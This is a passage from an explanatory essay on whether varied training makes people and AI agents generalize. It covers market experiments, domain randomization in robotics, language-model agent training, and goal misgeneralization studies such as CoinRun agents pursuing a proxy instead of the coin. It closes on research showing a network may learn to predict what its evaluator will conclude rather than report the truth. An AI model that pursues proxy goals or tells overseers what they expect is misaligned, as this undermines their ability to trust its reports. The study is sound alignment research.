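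In a later draft, Green and colleagues describe the expertise as "more heuristic than conceptual" and present the results as support for as-if reasoning. That interpretation makes sense within basketball, where experience had given the panel good rules of thumb, but the results with marbles show that those rules can stop working even in a similar setting. An older auction experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, which Green and colleagues also discuss, found something similar. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Participants learned to avoid overpaying by bidding only a fraction of their estimate, but they went back to overbidding when minor details of the auction changed.

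### Dealers and traders

The best evidence for transfer comes from people who buy and sell for a living. When people are given either a mug or a chocolate bar, many are reluctant to swap it for the other. Economists call this the *endowment effect*. This reluctance is expensive for dealers, who earn money by selling what they own.

In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), List gave 148 people at a sports-card show one of two pieces of memorabilia and offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted, because chance would have given half the people the item they liked less. About 45 percent of the dealers accepted, compared with about 23 percent of the ordinary visitors.

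In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004), List then tested more than 375 people with mugs and chocolate bars, which card dealers don't normally trade. Inexperienced consumers tended to keep whatever he had given them, but people with a lot of market experience showed little or no endowment effect. They had carried the habit of swapping to goods outside their trade, though the transaction itself was familiar, since dealers hear offers to swap one thing for another all day.

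Professional traders did worse than students in an experiment on *myopic loss aversion*, the tendency to take fewer good risks when checking the results more often. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), Michael Haigh and List tested 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units, with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. The average gain was a sixth of the stake.

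Suppose someone dislikes losses one and a half times as much as he likes gains, and is offered a bet with a two-thirds chance of losing 1 unit and a one-third chance of winning 2.5 units. He would reject a single bet because his expected loss, weighted for this dislike, is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, while his expected gain is 2.5 × 1/3 = 0.83. He would accept a package of three such bets because the chance of an overall loss falls from 67 to 30 percent, and the expected gain of 1.39 exceeds the weighted expected loss of 1.33. If he cared only about his average winnings, he should accept both offers.

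Some participants placed bets and saw the results every round, while others did both three rounds at a time. Students staked about 51 units with frequent results and 62 with infrequent ones. Traders staked about 45 and 75, so the frequency of results affected them more than students.

The traders may have learned this reaction on the job, where they watch prices all day. It also seems to affect their real decisions. In a field experiment by Francis Larson, List and Robert Metcalfe (2016), professional traders who saw prices less often invested 33 percent more in risky assets and made 53 percent more profit. If the reaction does affect real trading, then competition has not removed the weakness found in the laboratory.

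Evidence from other markets is mixed. Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, ran 116 experimental markets with 412 professionals and 502 students. The professionals' markets priced assets more accurately than the students', but they still developed bubbles when participants started with a lot of cash or received more during the session. Experience doesn't always remove the endowment effect either. Santosh Anagol, Vimal Balasubramaniam and Tarun Ramadorai (2018) studied lotteries for newly issued shares in India. Winners were much more likely than losers to own the shares even two years later, although losers could have bought them on the market. The gap was smaller among investors with more experience of such lotteries, but it persisted even among very experienced ones.

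### Variety or resemblance?

None of these experiments measured how varied the participants' experience had been, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of variety. They do show that experience with many cases isn't enough to ensure rational behavior in unfamiliar settings. A poker professional has played a huge number of hands, and a chess grandmaster has faced thousands of positions. But those positions all used the same board and pieces, and none gave the grandmaster a reason to look for winning totals in a sum.

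Transfer depended more on whether the new task looked like the old one than on whether the two shared the same mathematics. Dealers recognized an offer to swap even when it involved chocolate. Basketball experts did not recognize their forecasting problems when these were posed with jars of marbles. They had already answered the same questions about the same probabilities, but they performed as if the problems had a new structure. Anyone who judges a task's novelty by its mathematics will therefore expect too much transfer from people. O'Neill's card game would be an exception if the footballers really played it well, so Wooders's reanalysis of their play matters here.

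Fund managers' experience also seems tied to particular settings. Spalt reports in *Learning By Doing* that mutual fund managers do better in industries where they have gained experience on the job. The study compares the same manager across industries at the same time, so differences in talent between managers alone can't explain the result. The basic principles of valuing a company change little from one industry to another, but knowing them was evidently not enough for managers to do as well in industries where they had less experience.

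A direct test of breadth would compare dealers with equally long careers, some who had traded one kind of goods and some who had traded many. If variety matters, those who had traded many kinds should do better at a task equally unfamiliar to both groups. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether card dealers swapped mugs freely because they had handled so many different cards or because they had made so many swaps.

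### Did the others leave, or did these people learn?

Even clear evidence that veterans act rationally would not show how they came to do so. Suppose 100 people start dealing in cards, of whom 40 swap freely and 60 are reluctant to part with what they own. After ten years, 30 of the free swappers and 15 of the others are still in business. Two-thirds of the surviving dealers now swap freely, although nobody has changed. Alternatively, suppose 45 dealers survive for reasons unrelated to how they trade. If 18 of them swapped freely from the start and 12 of the other 27 learn to, then 30 of the 45 again swap freely. An experimenter who tests only the survivors will get the same result in both cases.

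If the market merely kept dealers who had never minded parting with things, they probably behave the same way at home, but if they learned to let go at the card table, the habit may depend on being there. Selection can also favor a trait that has little to do with the one being tested. Football clubs choose players far more for speed and ball control than for unpredictability at penalties, so any skill at minimax play more likely comes from practice.

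Researchers can separate the two by following the same people over time or by giving experience to people chosen at random. List retested some of the card collectors in his 2003 study and concluded that market experience itself had helped to weaken the endowment effect. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010), Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard made randomly chosen participants give up their goods in a series of exchanges. Those participants showed no endowment effect in a later test.

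Learning can therefore produce the dealers' behavior without anyone going out of business, and in far less time than a career. Engelmann and Hollard also explain why people may not learn the same lesson in an ordinary market. Nobody there has to trade, so people who are wary of swapping can avoid it and never find out that it does them no harm.

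## What happens when machines are trained in many simulated worlds?

The dealers, footballers and traders had whatever experience their careers gave them, but engineers who train a machine in simulation choose its environments. They can vary friction while keeping gravity constant, for example, and they know exactly which conditions the machine has encountered. Their experiments are therefore the most direct tests so far of whether broad experience produces behavior that generalizes.

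### Making the real world a new draw

Robots learn slowly and break things, so researchers often train them in simulators. But no simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy trained in only one can come to depend on details that are wrong. *Domain randomization* trains the policy in many versions of the simulator instead. Engineers choose a range for each property they are unsure of, such as friction, mass, lighting and the delay between a command and a movement. At the start of every practice run, the simulator draws a value from each range. Training adjusts a single policy to earn the highest average reward over all the runs, and the engineers then install that policy on the real robot. If the real values all lie within the ranges, the real world is like another of the simulated worlds the policy was trained on.

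*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), by Josh Tobin and colleagues, showed that a vision network trained in varied simulations can work in the real world. The team trained a network to locate objects on a table using only unrealistic simulated images with random textures, lights, camera positions and clutter. On real camera images, the network was accurate to about 1.5 centimeters, and a robot using it grasped the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The variety of textures mattered more than the number of images. With 1,000 textures, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000, but accuracy fell sharply with fewer textures.

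A range of worlds is a problem for a policy that can't tell them apart. Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it slides exactly 1 meter, and the table's friction coefficient is either 0.2 or 0.4. The right starting speed is about 2 meters per second on the slippery table and 2.8 on the rougher one. A policy that always pushes at 2.4 is a generalist, like the plant with medium roots. It overshoots by 47 centimeters on the slippery table and stops 27 centimeters short on the rougher one.

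A policy with memory can use its first push as a measurement. If the puck slides 1.47 meters, the table is the slippery one, and the second push can be exactly right. Nobody has to program this inference, as with the networks that learned to forecast coin tosses.

If the next table has a friction coefficient of 0.6, a policy that has learned to sort tables into two kinds will treat it as the rougher kind, push the puck at 2.8 meters per second and leave it 33 centimeters short every time. A policy that has learned to push harder whenever the puck stops short will reach the target in a few tries. On the two training tables, both policies could hit the target on every push after the first.

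### The hand and the toy giraffe

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) applied the method to a much harder problem. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and a network with memory controlled the fingers. Training began in one simulated world. Whenever the network did well enough at the edge of a simulation parameter's range, the program widened that range, so the worlds became more varied as the network improved.

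For the hardest scrambles, the hand had to complete 43 moves in a row without dropping the cube. The best policy finished in 2 of 10 attempts and got at least halfway in 6. On average it completed about 27 moves, while a policy trained on ranges that engineers had set manually completed fewer than 2. The best policy had also trained for much longer, so the wider ranges may not explain the whole difference.

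The researchers then put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied two of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. None of these objects had appeared in the simulator. The hand could still make most of its moves, though less well than before.

The toy giraffe was a less novel test than it looked, because the simulator had already pushed the cube with random forces, and a prod from a toy is another such force. A glove mainly changes the friction and the shape of the fingertips, which the simulator had also varied. These tests show that the training ranges were wide enough to cover some disturbances nobody had planned for. They are weaker evidence of how the hand would handle something whose effects had no counterpart in training.

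Tests in simulation gave better evidence that the policy identified its world while acting. Its first few moves in a run were slow, and later ones were faster. When the researchers erased its memory, changed the physics or disabled a joint partway through, it slowed down and then sped up again. A fixed set of movements that happened to suit every world would not produce this pattern.

### Unseen levels and unseen games

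Karl Cobbe and colleagues measured how many environments such training needs in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their Procgen benchmark consists of 16 video games in which a program generates a practically unlimited number of levels. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did far better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels in some games, the same kind of threshold as for the regression networks.

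Each agent played only one game, and the unseen levels were newly generated levels of that game. DeepMind varied the games as well in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its agents trained in XLand, a three-dimensional environment where a program generated the landscapes and games. Goals combined simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow pyramid while an opponent did not. Training covered about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

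Without further training, the agents earned some reward on nearly all the generated test tasks that a person could solve. They could also take part in hand-designed games such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. They often worked by trial and error, moving objects around until the goal conditions held and then staying put. Someone who assumed that the agents maximize reward would correctly predict that they reach many unfamiliar goals, but would expect them to take a shorter route than they do.

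*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a second version that required the agent to adapt. Worlds could have hidden rules, for example that two objects turn into a third when they touch. The agent had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, so it could discover a rule early and use it later. After training on a pool of 25 billion tasks, it improved on held-out tasks within a few attempts, about as fast as human players did. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks adapted less well.

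Even billions of tasks left a great deal unvaried:

| Training worlds | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cube-solving hand | Friction, sizes, weights, delays, appearance | The hand, the type of cube, the kinds of move |
| Procgen | Layout and look of the levels | The rules and controls of each game |
| XLand, 2021 | Landscapes, objects, goals, other players | The agent's body, the physics, the parts from which goals were built |
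| XLand, 2023 | Also the hidden rules about objects | The agent's body, the physics, the form a rule could take |

An XLand agent facing a new rule was like the sophisticated player facing a new game with dishes she knows. The agent had already practiced discovering rules of that form billions of times. Most of the held-out tasks were therefore new draws or new combinations. An example of new structure would have been a world where objects changed overnight or gravity pulled sideways.

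### Four hundred puzzles

Recent work on training across many environments mostly concerns language models that act as agents. Such a model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training makes behavior that earned a reward more likely. The model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so it may be familiar with an environment that was not used in reinforcement learning.

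Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of how the number of environments affects generalization, in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem and check the answers. One program asks the model to sort a list of numbers, another to complete a Sudoku grid and another to find the antiderivative of a function. Each program makes its problems harder once the model correctly answers 90 percent of the hardest current ones, much as OpenAI widened the ranges of simulated conditions for its robot hand.

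The researchers set aside 50 of these environments at random and generated 2,500 test problems from them. They then trained each of four models separately on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining environments, keeping everything else the same. Each larger set included all the smaller ones. For all four models, training on more environments led to higher accuracy on the 50 unseen ones.

More data can't explain this benefit, because even a single environment can produce unlimited problems. But the researchers used only one series of nested sets, so the benefit might partly reflect which environments they added at each step. The test environments posed kinds of problems that the model had not practiced, but they were a random sample from the collection that supplied the training set. Baxter's theorem covers this case, with each environment as a task.

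Zeng and colleagues also trained a small model on all 400 of their environments after it had stopped improving on its original training data. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic from outside the collection rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the original data raised it by 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computing. The skills therefore carried over to some extent, but the number of environments may not be the reason, because the two sets of data differed in many other ways.

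The same problem affects a comparison in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026). A model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four coding environments did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The first set was more varied but also artificial, so either difference could explain the result.

### When another environment makes things worse

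Sorting numbers and solving Sudoku both involve reading a problem and writing an answer. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, chose environments that differ in what the agent sees, what it can do and how it learns of a mistake. WebShop is an online store, SearchQA a quiz with a search engine, TextCraft a crafting game, ALFWorld a household with chores and BabyAI a grid of rooms. They trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the larger of their two models:

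| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+58** | +2 | +7 | −2 | +12 |
| SearchQA | +18 | **+15** | +2 | −10 | +13 |
| TextCraft | +10 | +1 | **+47** | +5 | +11 |
| ALFWorld | +6 | −2 | +3 | **+65** | +6 |
| BabyAI | −18 | −2 | +6 | +2 | **+22** |

Scores rose by an average of about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Within a single environment, WebShop, training on only the easy half of the tasks raised the score on the hard half from 17 to 78 percent. A change of rules and controls, which is at least partly new structure, was a far greater obstacle than a change of difficulty.

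The most informative entry is the loss of 18 points after training in BabyAI, which lists the currently possible actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on this list and chose invalid actions in environments without one. Every training case included the list, so training never penalized the dependence. The fixed-markup baker had the same weakness while the supermarket stayed open.

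Training in a second environment did not necessarily improve performance in a new one. A model trained only in TextCraft scored 38 percent in WebShop. After further training in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell to 23 percent, below its score before any of this training. The order of training also mattered. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored almost 16 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order. A measure of breadth based only on the set of environments cannot explain that difference. Training in all five environments together gave strong results in each, but left no unseen environment for testing generalization.

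*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with four environments and a different model. In early experiments, scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. The researchers then looked for features of a training environment that limit this decline, and found that resemblance to the test environment was not the main one. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for tasks in a simulated science laboratory than training on household chores did, although the chores look much more like laboratory work.

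Two other features predicted transfer better: how much information the agent has to read at each step, and how much planning the tasks take. With only four environments, many other differences could explain the results equally well. But the researchers tested the first feature directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent read, without changing the task, and performance in unseen environments consistently improved. In this text version of domain randomization, the agent has to pick out what matters from changing clutter, so it has less opportunity to rely on a fixed layout.

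Learning to predict an environment may transfer better than learning to act in it. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's commands. It trained only on command-line terminals, where its score rose by 14.2 points. Scores also rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to external tools, none of which were in this training. The researchers attribute these wider gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that training may have mostly brought out knowledge the model already had.

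These results are hard to compare because researchers count environments differently. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) propose that two environments are different only if some way of acting would lead to different observations or feedback in them. By this standard, a thousand shopping requests in the same store are a thousand tasks in one environment. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents learn to adapt only by meeting new sets of rules, and that more tasks or more practice under the old rules mainly improve competence within them. But the results from BabyAI suggest that a new set of rules can also teach a bad habit. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but have done little to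 measure how diverse a collection of environments is.

### Familiar services in new pairs

Testing agents on new combinations of familiar environments falls between Zeng's tests on unseen puzzles and Xi's on unseen rules. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) built simulated services, such as flight booking, hotels and restaurants, and tasks that require several of them, such as reserving a table near the hotel for a time after the flight lands. They then tested the agent on pairs of services it had trained on separately but never together.

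| Model size (parameters) | Gain on familiar pairs | Gain on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 6.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 4 billion | 30.0 points | 24.0 points |
| 8 billion | 28.0 points | 16.0 points |

The gain is the increase, from before training to after, in the share of tasks that a model completed in full. The two smaller models kept about 80 percent of their gain when the pair was new, while the largest kept 57 percent. A larger model therefore does not automatically generalize better to new combinations.

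Practice at combining services seems to matter, as well as practice with each one. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of the same model, one on tasks within single services and the other on tasks that crossed services. On demanding tasks from outside benchmarks, the original model met all the goals and constraints together in 5 percent of the cases examined, the single-service version in none, and the cross-service version in 8.3 percent. Training on single services made the agent better at completing later steps but not at meeting every requirement at once.

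The second version's success rate was still low, and Yu and colleagues note that their tests don't establish reliable performance in entirely new services. All the language-model training experiments described here used models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the gains may differ in size for those larger models.

### Easy questions, asked again

The leading models have been trained on more varied material than any agent in these experiments. Such systems have won gold medals in programming contests and made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models like these are reliable on simple tasks. Its 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants, include counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them and naming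 the colors of particular letters in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4. They evidently had the ability, because all five reached 100 percent when they needed only one success in several tries. Some drop is inevitable when errors are scattered. If each answer has an independent 97 percent chance of being right, four answers will all be correct only 89 percent of the time.

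Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong at least once in four tries, so these questions are not a fair sample of easy ones. Reliability on ordinary easy questions is probably higher. The test still shows that failures occur on some of the mildest novelty, since a close variant of a familiar question is a new draw or very nearly one.

Treating the model as if it were an optimizer here means predicting that it will give the right answer. Over a thousand separate questions of this kind, that prediction is right about 970 times. But the prediction is the same for all four variants in a family, so a forecaster can't use it to identify the 30 or so failures or explain why the model gets one variant right and the next one wrong. Those failures matter more than the average if a single wrong answer makes a process break down.

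Knowing the model's weaknesses helps more in predicting its answers than knowing its goal. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A forecaster who expects right answers to text questions, but is less sure about questions that depend on a picture, will therefore do better than one who assumes the model optimizes on every question. But that forecaster has partly given up the as-if approach, because the prediction now depends on how the model works.

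Longer tasks leave more room for chance. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) had three models attempt each of a set of tasks 50 times. They chose tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so the outcomes were harder to predict than on most tasks. The instructions and starting situation were identical on every attempt at a task, so nobody could have predicted which attempts would succeed from the situation and the agent's goal alone.

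The researchers could often tell successful runs from failed ones by what the agent did. They trained a small network to compare a run with a few earlier runs of the same task whose outcomes were known. In the best case, given one successful run and one failed run, the network rated the successful one higher 95 percent of the time. It also worked on tasks it had not been trained on, and one version could make confident predictions well before a run ended. However, it needed examples of both success and failure on the same task, so it can't be used to judge an agent's first attempt at a new task.

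## If the ability carries over, does the aim carry over too?

Predicting an agent's behavior by treating it as an optimizer requires specifying what it optimizes. An agent can be as skillful in a new situation as in familiar ones and still surprise a forecaster who is wrong about its goal. An accurate world model doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't contain an objective. The risk is greatest when a proxy accompanied success in every environment used for selection. Agents that pursued the proxy then did as well as agents that pursued the objective, so selection could not favor one over the other.

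### Why people like food

People don't have as many descendants as they could, even though natural selection favors whatever leaves more of them. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) point out that birth rates fell as incomes rose, and that people readily give up expected offspring for other goods. They also ask why anyone cares about food for its own sake, when it matters to selection only as a means to descendants. Their answer is that individuals know too little to value it only as a means. Robson had earlier argued for utility functions on different grounds, that they help animals cope with new odds.

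Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model an animal that can accept or reject an option, such as eating food that is risky to get. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The probability of success is *p* if the animal eats and *q* if it doesn't, and the animal has only imperfect signals of both. If it interpreted the signals correctly, it would do best by caring only about success. If it misinterprets them when the choice is close, it does better if it also likes eating for its own sake.

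In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. *q* is always one-third, but the animal's impression of *q* is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal that cares only about success eats whenever *p* is higher than its impression of *q*, and it succeeds 50 percent of the time. If it also likes eating, by an amount worth one-third of a success, it succeeds 52.5 percent of the time. An animal that knew *q* would succeed 55.6 percent of the time, so the liking recovers about half of the success lost by not knowing *q*.

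Better information would make the liking unnecessary, but Samuelson and Swinkels think selection can adjust tastes far more easily than it can build in knowledge. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more. Selection would have to search through vastly more possibilities to build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Individuals can't learn everything from experience either, because many generations may live in plenty before a famine comes.

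Like Robson and Robalino, Rayo and Robson leave lasting facts, such as the value of food, to selection and local ones to the individual. Under certain conditions, they prove, an individual makes the best use of both kinds by maximizing expected offspring plus a second term that depends on the action. In their simplest case, this utility is

offspring − λ/(1 − λ) × (*x* − *s*)²

where *x* is the action, *s* is the action that ancestral experience favors, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. An individual whose own information favors *t* then chooses *x* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*.

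Suppose ancestral experience favors eating 3,000 calories a day, a woman's own information favors 2,000, and λ, the weight on ancestral experience, is 0.75. She eats 2,750, which is the best compromise as long as the ancestral figure is still relevant. If food becomes permanently abundant and 2,000 is now the right amount, she still eats 2,750. A forecaster who assumes that she maximizes offspring will predict 2,000, which is 750 calories too low, while one who knows her evolved utility function will predict correctly.

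The strength of such a taste depends on more than how much the thing matters for survival. In a revised version of their paper, Rayo and Robson reject the common view that the two are proportional. Their earlier draft gives the example of a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. People rarely have a good reason to approach a bear but often have a good reason to cross a river, so fear of rivers has to leave more room for judgment.

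Both models show that selection could favor such tastes, but not that it did. Rayo and Robson say only that the mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, mainly because of contraception. Samuelson and Swinkels cite evolutionary psychologists who blame "anachronistic utility functions" for the struggle not to overeat. If that is right, more variety in the ancestral food supply might not have helped, because a liking for rich food is useful both in a famine and in times of plenty when another famine may follow.

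### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a similar mismatch on purpose. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places.

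The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Only the coin ever earned points, so the designers had not rewarded the wrong thing. The agents' skill did carry over, so the number of levels was not the problem either.

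The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When the coin was moved in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents missed the moved coin far less often in testing, and higher percentages reduced the misses further. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin had some effect on their behavior.

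How much the coin's position varies during training also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agents then collected coins anywhere. In a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over a fairly large area during training.

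"Go right" only approximately describes what the CoinRun agents had learned. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. The actor and critic had thus learned different proxies, and someone who had inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

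Another of their games has the same structure as the taste for food. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, which required keys. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good policy because keys were scarce. The agents treated keys as an end rather than a means. This was most visible in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

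### Training on the levels that separate the goals

A few unusual levels corrected the CoinRun agents, but a few aren't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. They prove that ordinary training can fail when such levels are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, an agent that scores zero on all of them can still meet this standard.

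Their alternative is to minimize the agent's largest regret, where regret is the gap between its score on a level and the best achievable score. A second program, the adversary, looks for the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in its usual corner, but a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere until the agent goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if this process comes within 0.01 of its optimum, the agent's average score will be within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of the levels the adversary can choose.

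They tested this in three maze games. In two of the games, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1 percent. Regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. Agents trained with the most flexible adversary and exact regret figures pursued the true goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

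Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable score on every level, which is rarely possible outside small games. When the same adversary had to estimate regret from the best score so far, it did worse than domain randomization in the game with keys and chests. Agents seldom scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates missed much of the regret there.

The method also works only if it can reach distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. When the original mixture contained no such levels, regret-based training succeeded only if the adversary could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of its corner. Markets and natural selection have no such adversary and test agents only in the situations that arise.

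### A thousand woods and three more

Selection can rule out a proxy only if the environments vary it independently of the objective. In at least some of them, following the proxy must lead to a worse result, and those environments must affect the overall result enough for selection to act on the difference.

For example, a breeder keeps dogs that find truffles. Each wood has two likely spots, only one of which has truffles. In a thousand ordinary woods, the truffles are always under an oak, in damp soil and at the spot where the handler slows down. A dog can succeed by following the scent or any of these three signs. In three other woods, one sign is at the wrong spot:

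| Woods | Oak | Damp soil | Handler slows | Rules that find the truffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary woods | Right spot | Right spot | Right spot | Scent, oak, soil, handler |
| Wood A | Wrong spot | Right spot | Right spot | Scent, soil, handler |
| Wood B | Right spot | Wrong spot | Right spot | Scent, oak, handler |
| Wood C | Right spot | Right spot | Wrong spot | Scent, oak, soil |

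Woods A, B and C eliminate all of the four rules except scent, while the other thousand woods eliminate none. But if the breeder tests each dog in all 1,003 woods and keeps those that succeed at least 99 percent of the time, a dog that always goes to the oak will pass with 1,002 successes. Testing only in the three unusual woods would be more informative.

Even with those three woods, a dog can find the truffles every time by following a bad rule, which is to go where most of the signs are. The rule works because each wood has two signs at the right spot and only one at the wrong spot. To rule that dog out, the breeder needs a fourth wood where two signs are at the wrong spot.

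Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general result of this kind. They studied a method, introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), that looks for features from which the same predictor is best in every training environment. Their model has stable features, whose relationship to the right answer never changes, like the scent, and misleading features, whose relationship to it varies, like the signs. In the linear case, the method's best solution relies only on the stable features if and only if there are more environments than misleading features. With three misleading features, it therefore needs at least four environments. With fewer, some combination of the misleading features looks equally dependable in all of them, and using it lowers the training error.

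An ordinary wood could serve as this method's fourth environment because the signs total +3 there instead of +1, so their relationship to the truffles varies. A breeder who checks only whether the dog found truffles would not notice this difference. A thousand ordinary woods would be no better than one, because the theorem requires the misleading features to vary between environments in ways that don't duplicate each other.

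The other assumptions are also strong. The learner must observe a linear mixture of the features, and each feature must follow a bell curve around an average that depends on the right answer. The learner must also have unlimited data from every environment and know which environment each example came from. A population under natural selection has no record of which environment each result came from, because selection adds up the results across environments.

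The guarantee does not hold without linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features on nearly all the training data but relies on misleading ones in environments moderately different from those in training. If the misleading relationships reverse in those new environments, the predictor is almost always wrong. Ruling this out requires training environments that roughly cover the possible ones. In that case, ordinary training should work about as well.

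Some learners need far fewer environments than the theorem suggests. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the way misleading features vary together also differs randomly between environments. Its algorithm discards features in stages, using a new group of environments each time, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features. Ordinary training gets no such benefit from the added randomness. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) shows that having more categories to predict also reduces the number needed. With 100 misleading features and 10 categories, its algorithm needs 11 environments instead of 101. Two environments were often enough in the experiments in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. But none of these methods can detect a misleading feature that behaves the same way in every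 environment.

### Can variety separate them by accident?

Nobody has to know the proxies beforehand if the environments vary enough. If a proxy doesn't match the objective in a random 1 percent of environments, the chance that it matches in all of 500 environments is about 0.7 percent. The CoinRun results support this reply, since agents trained with coins scattered over one-fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, even reports success with an agent that kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there.

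However, complex environments contain many proxies. If there were a thousand of the kind just described, about seven would hold in all 500 environments. A single exception may also not be enough to rule out a proxy, as the 10 percent threshold in two of Abdel Sadek's games shows.

Accidental variety among environments does not separate a proxy from the aim it stands in for if the proxy holds in every environment available for selection. No ancestral human environment contained anything like reliable contraception, so sex could lead to children everywhere. More variety in climate, diet or predators would not have separated the desire for sex from having descendants.

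Human approval can be a proxy of this kind in AI training. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and a network learns to give the same labels. It could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer will conclude. If the engineer is always right during training, both aims produce the same answers. The answers differ on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice, but the engineer can't label that code correctly.

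Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training may then produce a network that predicts the evaluator, even if every label was correct. Their result assumes that training doesn't favor one agent over another that does equally well, so it shows only that this can happen. An inductive bias toward honest answers could still lead training to produce a network that answers honestly.

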